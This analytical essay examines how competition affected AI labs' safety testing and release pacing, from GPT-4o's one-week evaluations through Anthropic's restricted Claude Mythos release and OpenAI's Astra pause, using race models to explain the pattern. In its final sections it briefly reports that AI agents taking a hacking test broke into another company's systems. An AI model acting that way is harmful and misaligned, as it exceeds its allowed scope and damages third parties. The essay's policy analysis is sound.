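By spring 2024 OpenAI had little or no capability lead left. If the lead made OpenAI patient with GPT-4, its later releases should look more hurried, and several do. Claude Mythos allows a check on this idea from the opposite case, because Anthropic was ahead of its rivals when it held that model back in 2026.

### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had taken first place in the Chatbot Arena in March, and an updated GPT-4 had only recently regained it.

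GPT-4o was the first major model to go through the Preparedness Framework, the review procedure OpenAI announced in December 2023. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that testers had compressed the evaluations into one week. Three people familiar with the matter told the paper that some of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry so that OpenAI could meet a launch date set by its leaders. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

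Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said the company had held back some multimedia features for further safety work and would allow more time in future. A member of the preparedness team, speaking anonymously, said a week had been enough to complete the tests but agreed that the timing was "squeezed".

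He also described preparations that make the week look less careless. The team had rehearsed and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it had agreed with Mira Murati that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This plan reduced the danger of releasing an unsafe model, but it also meant that a bad result could change which version OpenAI released without delaying the launch.

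A week of testing is not obviously worse than what GPT-4's launch version received, since OpenAI ran its last adversarial tests on that version four days before release. But outside experts had already spent months testing earlier versions of GPT-4, which is a bigger difference. Nobody in the Post's article blamed Google for the rush, and OpenAI's leaders might have chosen the same date without a competitor. Still, Google's conference the next day gave them an obvious reason not to postpone.

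### Faster tests and a clause about rivals

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One called this "reckless" and said it was the time to be "more cautious, not less". City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, and that some researchers thought the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons.

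A few days later, on 15 April, OpenAI published a new version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which kept biological and chemical weapons as one of the three risk areas the company would track most closely. According to the framework, OpenAI needed faster tests because new reasoning methods let it improve its models with less training than before, so it was releasing them more often. OpenAI would run automated tests on every model the framework covered, with warning scores set in advance. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, could then ask for a "deep dive", such as red teaming by experts or a laboratory study.

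This answers part of the criticism, because an automated test can take months to build but little time to run. A few days of testing in 2025 may therefore have covered more than a few days in 2022. But such tests find only what their designers thought to look for. The tester who used GPT-4 to find and order a chemical was improvising, and a fixed set of questions would probably have missed what the tester found.

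The new framework also dealt directly with competition. OpenAI used the label "High" for models that could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, by which it meant thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. "Critical" models could open up new routes to such harm. OpenAI promised not to release either kind without adequate safeguards, and to protect Critical models during development too. However, if another developer released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own requirements in that area. It set four conditions:

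- It must rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this.
- It must judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

The argument for the clause is that OpenAI's refusals prevent less harm once an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. OpenAI included the last condition to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", but it still allows a large reduction in safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards block 95 percent of dangerous requests and a rival's block 40 percent, OpenAI could lower its own to 50 percent and still satisfy the last condition. Only the second condition could prevent this, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition. Fortune (2025) reported criticism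 of the clause soon after OpenAI published it.

A company with a long lead could not use this clause, because no rival would have a system dangerous enough to trigger it. The clause is therefore OpenAI's clearest written acknowledgement that it might relax its own requirements once others had caught up, though it does not show that OpenAI ever did so.

### OpenAI's code red

On 1 December 2025 Altman declared a code red in a memo to staff, three years after ChatGPT had prompted Google to declare one. Google had released Gemini 3 two weeks earlier and added it to its search engine on the first day. The new model outperformed ChatGPT on several benchmarks, according to MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025).

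OpenAI still had far more users. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, reported that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users and Gemini had 650 million monthly users. The gap was wider than it looks, because a monthly count includes people who use a product only once or twice. But Altman told staff, "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT." OpenAI was burning through cash and counting on raising another $100 billion, so even a modest loss of users to Google could have hurt it.

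Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* reported that OpenAI postponed its advertising plans, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse. Altman wanted staff to work instead on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable, more personal and better at producing images. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) described a "surge" to improve the chatbot, but reported that Altman had not said which fixes came first. Altman also promised a new reasoning model the following week and said it beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests.

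The memo is good evidence that OpenAI felt pressure to race, but mainly on products. The company gave up short-term advertising income to defend ChatGPT's popularity, and some of the work it delayed, such as autonomous agents, carried risks of its own. The reasoning model must have been almost finished when Altman wrote the memo, so the code red could have shortened only the last stage of its testing, and there is no public evidence that it did. OpenAI had also launched products quickly in 2023, when no rival had anything as good as GPT-4. Competition clearly changed what its staff worked on in 2025, but it is less clear that they worked faster.

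### Claude Mythos and the nine-week restriction

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside partners that would use the model to protect important software, including Google and Microsoft. More than 40 other organisations also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use.

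Anthropic's reason was that Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, so it wanted defenders to fix as much as possible first. It also needed better ways to block dangerous requests before it could offer such a model to everyone.

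Anthropic had started using an early version internally on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. The company's scaling policy did not require the restriction. Simon Willison, who had no part in the project, wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) that he thought the restriction was necessary.

Independent tests support the claim that Claude Mythos Preview was ahead. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. No model had completed it before. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16 steps. The simulated network had no active defenders, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed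 against a well-protected one.

The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the same trend. Together the figures suggest a lead of months over OpenAI, and probably less than a year, although they compare each model with the trend and not directly with its rival.

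Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws in the first place. Anthropic's partners had suddenly started looking much harder, helped by free credits from Anthropic, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw.

On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it wrote that no developer that it knew of, including itself, had yet built the safeguards needed for a general release. It expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months.

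One week later, Anthropic released a model of this class to the public. The company described the safeguards as "now robust enough for a general release" (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, noted that Anthropic had initially thought Mythos too dangerous to release.

Anthropic may have got the safeguards ready in seven days by lowering its ambitions. On 2 June it wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, but the ones it launched were deliberately broad. Claude Fable 5 passed requests about cybersecurity, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to a weaker model, including some harmless ones. Anthropic wrote that it had accepted this to release the model as soon as it safely could. Testers in a public bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal way around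 the safeguards, though AISI made some progress towards one in a short trial.

The public therefore waited nine weeks for a model of this class, and the restriction on its most dangerous abilities lasted longer. Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed, went only to selected organisations. Anthropic suspended access to both on 12 June because of a US government directive. In October, the company was still limiting advanced cybersecurity abilities to professionals who qualified for one of three access levels.

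OpenAI responded to Mythos within a week by releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber on 14 April. This was a version of an existing model that refused fewer requests from security workers, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, beefed-up Trusted Access for Cyber program* (2026). OpenAI offered it to thousands of defenders whose identities it had checked. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* called this a direct response to Anthropic. But OpenAI had started the access programme in February, as Willison (2026) noted, so Mythos may have affected the programme's size and timing more than the decision to have one. OpenAI also limited access, though less tightly than Anthropic. Its reaction was milder than Google's reaction to ChatGPT, even though Anthropic had publicly described what its model could do.

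### Was it the lead or the danger?

The danger explains the form of Anthropic's restraint very well. The delay had a clear purpose because its partners could use each extra week to repair particular flaws. When forecasters favoured holding GPT-4 for another six months, they expected a somewhat calmer industry, a benefit that is much harder to see or measure.

The lead mattered too, because keeping Mythos from attackers would have done little good if they could buy an equally capable model elsewhere. Anthropic had made a similar argument about training only weeks before, in February, when it dropped a commitment to pause training if a model's abilities outran its control over them. In a passage of the new policy quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, this "could result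 in a world that is less safe". Anthropic restricted access to Mythos but kept training, and it had a new model, Mythos 5, ready two months after announcing the first.

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, helps separate the two explanations. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had also recently had a serious accident, not involving Astra, in which AI agents taking a hacking test compromised another company's systems.

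OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also held its largest planned run while it improved its security and monitoring. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical and reported that the large run had restarted on 28 August. Two days after that report, the company began releasing Astra, at first only to businesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

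OpenAI evidently slowed down without a comfortable lead, since Semafor described it as trying to regain the initiative. OpenAI did not invoke the clause about rivals' safeguards in either post, although Anthropic already had a public model of similar power. A concrete danger alone was apparently enough to make OpenAI delay, including by deliberately slowing training, which there is little evidence it did in 2023.

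But OpenAI began releasing Astra only 27 days after its warning, less than half the time between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. Altman had said in August that he wanted Astra to be generally available and did not believe in keeping powerful models "to a chosen few", according to Benzinga's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says Astra AI Will Be ‘Generally Available’* (2026). This would fit a simple account in which danger makes a company delay a release and the size of its lead determines how long it can wait.

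Two cases are too few to establish that. OpenAI may have had a lead that outsiders couldn't see, since it said when it released Astra that the model surpassed Anthropic's best. It was also following a rule it had written in advance, and it told the US government about the delay. Both could have made it more cautious whatever its rivals were doing.

### Comparison with GPT-4

| Model | Position of the developer | Reported time |
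|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Nine to 12 months ahead | Seven months from training to release, six of them including safety work |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Roughly level with Anthropic | One week for the main safety tests |
| New OpenAI models, April 2025 | Several close rivals | Days for safety tests |
| OpenAI reasoning model, December 2025 | Google ahead on several benchmarks | Testing time unknown |
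| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Months ahead in cybersecurity | Six weeks of internal use, then nine weeks before a public model of its class |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Close competition with Anthropic | 27 days from the first warning to release |

The two models whose developers were clearly ahead had the longest waits, as one would expect if a lead gives developers time to be cautious. But the last column mixes several kinds of waiting. GPT-4's seven months include work on products and on running the model efficiently, while GPT-4o's week covers one round of tests on a nearly finished version. Comparing the two directly makes OpenAI's later testing look worse than it was.

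The two models with long waits were also unusually large advances, which need more testing however close the competition is.

In 2022, testing relied heavily on people working by hand, but three years later OpenAI could run automated tests on every new model. When the company finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, it had little revenue and had not yet launched ChatGPT. By the time of the code red, it had hundreds of millions of users to keep and investors who expected rapid growth. Those pressures might have shortened its tests even if Google had never caught up.

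The evidence is also uneven. The public knows about GPT-4o's week of testing because unhappy employees described it to a newspaper, and a month of quiet testing would not have led to such a story. A fair comparison would require the date each model's main training ended, which OpenAI has seldom published since GPT-4, and how long testers had with the released version.

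## Explanations for OpenAI's pace

OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT while holding back GPT-4, a much stronger model. In 2023 it launched something new every few weeks but apparently trained nothing meant to surpass GPT-4. An explanation of its pace has to account for both what it rushed and what it held back. The table lists the main cases, including three from other companies.

| Case | Believed challenger | Actual challenger | Pressure from partners or customers | Hurried | Held |
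|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT, Nov 2022 | Anthropic, by rumour | Nobody known to be about to launch | Little, though OpenAI was raising money | The chatbot, in two weeks | GPT-4 |
| OpenAI: GPT-4, Mar 2023 | Rivals in general | Anthropic behind, Google further behind | Microsoft wanted it for Bing | Little sign of hurry | The model, for seven months |
| Microsoft: Bing, Feb 2023 | Google | Google, in search | Its large investment in OpenAI | The chatbot and the test in India | Long conversations, after complaints |
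| Google: Bard, Mar 2023 | OpenAI and Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft | Nervous investors | The chatbot and its safety review | Earlier chatbots, for years |
| Anthropic: Claude, 2022–23 | None named | OpenAI, from Nov 2022 | Little | Nothing | The chatbot, for at least six months |
| OpenAI: products, 2023 | Google, for the image features | No equal model until December | Strong demand from subscribers and developers | Apps, plugins, later the image features | The image features, for six months |
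| OpenAI: GPT-4's successor, 2023–24 | Google | Google, then Anthropic | Customers needed the same chips | Arrakis, which failed | GPT-5, probably not by choice |
| OpenAI: GPT-4o, May 2024 | Probably Google | Anthropic and Google | Unknown | The main safety tests | Some multimedia features |
| OpenAI: code red, Dec 2025 | Google | Google | Investors and 800 million users | Improvements to ChatGPT | Advertising and some agents |
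| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, Aug–Sept 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Unknown | Little sign of hurry | Some training, and the release |

Companies mostly rushed products but held back models. In many of the cases where a company faced pressure from a rival, it also faced pressure from customers, partners or investors, so the table alone is not enough to separate the two kinds of pressure.

### Fear of challengers

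OpenAI's leaders had reasons to doubt their lead, which may help explain why the company kept moving quickly. *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, a 2023 profile in the Atlantic, describes how quickly competitors had responded to OpenAI's earlier models. Four months after OpenAI released the first GPT in 2018, Google released BERT, a more flexible language model that got better press. After GPT-2, Google, Meta and others quickly began to train larger models. Altman had also run Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, and had seen large companies crush many small ones with good ideas. He said of OpenAI's early years that "Google had everything: all the talent, all the people, all the money".

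This is the best explanation for the rush to launch ChatGPT. It also fits the image features, which OpenAI held back for six months and then rushed out when Gemini was coming. It does not explain why OpenAI kept to its original date for GPT-4.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in such a race. Pairs of people played a game over at least five rounds. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

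The two researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher. They found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups, and players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. They then looked for other patterns among the 338 participants. The most reliable was that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had. Players who were further ahead chose it less often if both sides had just played safe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

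A bigger lead did not have this calming effect on players who had just made an unsafe choice themselves. If anything, the estimates suggest a slight effect in the opposite direction.

This only modestly supports the idea that leaders relax, since the researchers had not planned to test it. OpenAI's behaviour in November 2022, when a rumour about a competitor was enough to make it hurry, looks more like the response to an opponent's last move.

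### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the fear of being overtaken. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

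A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff is then just below *s* − Δ as well, because that is the chance that its AI works. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore has no reason to undercut the leader when

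*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *s* = min(1, Δ/*e*). Armstrong and colleagues explain this result only briefly, but the rest of the reasoning follows from the inequality.

If *e* = 0.5 and the gap is 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. If it chose 0.6 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4, for an expected payoff of almost 0.4 rather than the 0.3 it would get by losing. With a gap of 0.5, the leader can be completely safe. A long enough lead removes the danger, but teams that dislike each other more need a longer one. At *e* = 1, the leader needs a gap of 1 to be completely safe.

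The paper also has a result about what teams know about each other. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, so a high µ means skill matters more than cutting corners. The table shows the chance of disaster in a two-team race, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| *e* | µ | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
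| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, but has less reason to if it is strong, because it expects to win anyway. When capabilities are public, even two strong teams will take risks if their capabilities are close. Public knowledge can still be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little, as in the first row.

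### Why the model fits OpenAI badly

OpenAI's situation in November 2022 did not match any of those columns. It knew what GPT-4 could do but was wrong about what Anthropic was about to do, and in the model, teams never hold false beliefs about capabilities. If the true gap is 0.5 but the leader thinks it is 0.2, then at *e* = 0.5 it will choose a safety level of 0.4 when it could have chosen 1, creating a 60 percent chance of disaster that a correct estimate would have avoided. Nobody has measured Δ or *e* for OpenAI, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

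The race in the model also ends when somebody wins, whereas OpenAI faced a series of releases and could lose one without going out of business. It could rush out a weak AI model while holding back a strong one, which a single safety level can't represent. OpenAI was also competing for more than one thing, and its lead in capability helped little in the contest to launch the first popular chatbot. If Δ was close to zero in that contest, the formula predicts haste.

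The model fixes each team's capability from the start, but ChatGPT's release caused Google to reorganise itself around catching up. A release can therefore reduce the leader's advantage, Δ. Suppose Δ falls from 0.5 to 0.3. At *e* = 0.5, the leader could maintain complete safety (a level of 1) before the release, but only 0.6 the next time. A leader that ignores this effect will release too early even if it judges its present lead correctly. OpenAI tried to estimate this kind of effect when it commissioned acceleration forecasts for GPT-4.

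The model roughly fits GPT-4, since OpenAI had a long lead and tested GPT-4 for months. It does not fit ChatGPT unless the prize was public attention. Even then, it omits customers and investors, who can push a company to move faster when no rival is close.

### Customers and the need for capital

The best commercial argument for OpenAI's pace is that a company can't remain a careful leader if it runs out of money. The Atlantic profile reported that the largest AI training runs had been doubling in scale about every six months. At that rate, they would have grown about elevenfold in the 21 months between the end of GPT-4's training and OpenAI's announcement of its next frontier model. Donations were unlikely to pay for this growth. OpenAI had added its for-profit arm to raise capital, and by 2023 that arm employed more than 99 percent of its staff. Altman said he would not take the company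 public but would otherwise raise "whatever it takes".

The same argument can apply to safety. OpenAI wrote in its February 2023 essay that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. If so, selling ChatGPT paid for the models that safety researchers needed.

Demand explains most of OpenAI's launches after GPT-4, but is a weaker explanation for ChatGPT's release, because the chatbot was free and staff expected few people to use it.

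Commercial pressure may also have slowed OpenAI's training. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a laboratory that divides its computing power among serving customers, research on stronger models, and safety research, so more for one use leaves less for the others. OpenAI's choice to use its scarce chips mostly for customers fits this explanation better than it fits fear of rivals. If the company had worried most about Gemini, it would probably have put more of them into a successor to GPT-4.

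A popular product could delay OpenAI's next model by some months. The delay was probably temporary, because revenue and investors' money later paid for more chips, which could help the company train the following model sooner.

### Iterative deployment

OpenAI says it released models early on principle. Altman told the Atlantic that the company could have "just built this in our building here for five more years" and produced something "jaw-dropping". But he said people would then have had no time to prepare for the shock, which he found "deeply unpleasant to imagine". He did not regret releasing ChatGPT and considered it a great public service.

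OpenAI's February 2023 essay argued for small steps partly because the company expected powerful AI to make progress in general much faster. It wanted to avoid having only "one shot to get it right". Most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, and OpenAI thought this made it very hard to plan without learning from real use. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued that researchers trying to control AI and politicians dealing with unemployment or misinformation will do better if they have concrete systems to think about.

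OpenAI's experience with GPT-4 supports part of this. About 50 outside testers could not find every piece of harmful advice in a model trained on so much text, and Altman acknowledged that people would use the technology "in ways that we didn't think about". Some of the company's leaders also thought that delay was itself harmful, which would have given them a reason to hurry even without rivals or investors. Greg Brockman said of GPT-4, "Every day it's sitting idle is a day lost for humanity."

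However, early release also speeds up competitors, which leaves society less time to prepare for the next system. According to the Atlantic, investors and large companies in the United States and China quickly moved tens of billions of dollars into research modelled on OpenAI's approach after ChatGPT's release. If a release gives people a year's warning but also brings dangerous systems a year closer, they are no better prepared. OpenAI acknowledged in its essay that a slower approach to powerful AI would be easier to make safe, but it did not explain how it would weigh the warning against the acceleration.

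Launching ChatGPT before GPT-4 gave the public about three and a half months' extra notice of chatbots. The trade-off looks poor, because the launch probably also brought Google's response forward by up to the same amount of time.

A developer that released models mainly so that society could adapt would also wait after each release, giving people time to adjust and safety researchers time to learn what they could. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than four months after ChatGPT and announced plugins nine days after that, too soon for society to have adapted to GPT-4.

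The principle of iterative deployment also does little to explain ChatGPT's timing, since it did not require staff to finish in two weeks. OpenAI launched ChatGPT quietly and without telling its own board, which is an odd way to warn the world. Altman may still have been sincere about the principle, since OpenAI had been releasing models in stages for years, and he may well have come to see the launch as a public service after it succeeded.

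The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* notes that learning from products in use also suits the company's commercial strategy. That doesn't make the belief false, but it makes it hard to tell whether the belief influenced OpenAI's pace. Clearer evidence would be cases where OpenAI gave up sales because it thought a release would do harm. GPT-4's testing may be one such case. Altman told The Atlantic about another possible case, a dangerous AI that OpenAI had built and would never release, but he wouldn't discuss what it did, so outsiders can't judge how much the company gave up.

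In the February essay, OpenAI also set itself the standard that safety progress should increase relative to capability progress, but it did not propose a way to measure this. The Superalignment team's reported shortage of chips suggests that the standard had little influence on budgets.

### Limits of chips and staff

OpenAI's pace may have reflected limits on chips and staff rather than patience. Elon Musk said in 2023 that high-end GPUs were "considerably harder to get than drugs". Large models also needed far more people than before. Brockman told the Atlantic that only a handful had worked on OpenAI's first two large language models, while more than 100 worked on GPT-4. Many of those people then had to launch and maintain a product.

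This is the best explanation for the long wait before GPT-4's successor. The Atlantic's reporter found no sign at OpenAI's offices that anyone wanted to stop. Altman and his researchers made clear that they wanted to keep building bigger models. "We are basically always prepping for a run," said Nick Ryder, a researcher.

The chip shortage can't explain everything that OpenAI held back, though. GPT-4 was already trained when its seven months of testing began, and much of that testing was about safety. Still, a leader with plenty of chips might have behaved quite differently in 2023, and OpenAI has had far more chips since.

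### Closer to dangerous capabilities

As far as anyone knows, none of the models in the 2022–23 cases could have caused a catastrophe. A leading developer might take risks with a chatbot that it would not take with a much more powerful system. Several published arguments bear on this, and they conflict.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's idea of a safety range, the highest level of capability a developer can develop or deploy safely. A developer has no need to hold back until its systems reach that limit, when only restraint can prevent unsafe development. If GPT-4 was within OpenAI's safety range, the company's speed in 2023 is poor evidence of what it would do at the limit. However, *Against racing to AGI* also argues that racing makes restraint harder. Racing also leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability, so a developer that races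 reaches the limit knowing less.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show how the risk of disaster could slow a leader. In their model, two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both race if the risk is low enough, but if it is high enough, perpetual racing is no longer stable and the leader has a reason to pause until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate risk, both outcomes are possible.

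In this model, even a cautious leader may move somewhat past the point safety research has reached before it slows down. Still, the model can explain why a company would race while building chatbots and slow down later. In 2023, OpenAI was in something like the low-risk case, where a leader has little reason to pause however far ahead it is.

Fudenberg and Koh also reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about information. They find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival can respond. Teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so they can use knowledge of a close rival only to decide how much risk to take, while firms that choose repeatedly can also use it to check that the rival is still holding back. The rumour about Claude supports the later view, since OpenAI would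 have had less reason to hurry if it had known that Anthropic was waiting.

Developers might not slow down as the danger grows if the prize grows too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of an AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. If the winner could turn a technical lead into a decisive advantage, even responsible developers might cut corners, and they would probably disagree about what was safe. In the terms of the 2013 model, this means *e* rises as the race nears its end, when caution matters most. A leader with a gap of 0.2 could maintain a safety level of 0.8 at *e* = 0.25, but only 0.2 at *e* = 1.

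Gan's calculations suggest why a worried laboratory might still not slow down alone. In his main example, three competing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule limiting their research, they would take 69 months. They move faster without the rule because each wants to win and counts only its own share of the danger it creates. If one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, the others slow down only partly, so most of the benefit depends on a rule that binds everyone. Gan chose the strength of competition so that the laboratories in the model would spend half their computing power on research, rather than measuring it in real companies, so the figures are best read as an illustration.

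In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into outside companies' systems during a test, Altman said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development," so that society had time to protect itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international system to pace development. Signatories said that competitive pressure prevented any laboratory from slowing down alone.

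In September Dario Amodei called for slower gains in capability, and Altman agreed within hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya objected that Amodei's real aim was to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. A leading company does benefit from a slowdown that keeps every company in its current position, so statements like these are weaker evidence than a delay that costs the speaker money.

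OpenAI has provided some of that evidence too. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety pressures* (2026) reported that, besides the pause over Astra, OpenAI put off the release of another model in late September because its own researchers had raised security concerns. Anthropic was close behind or ahead at the time, so the size of OpenAI's lead does not easily explain the delay. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies signed a White House accord that commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop new models.
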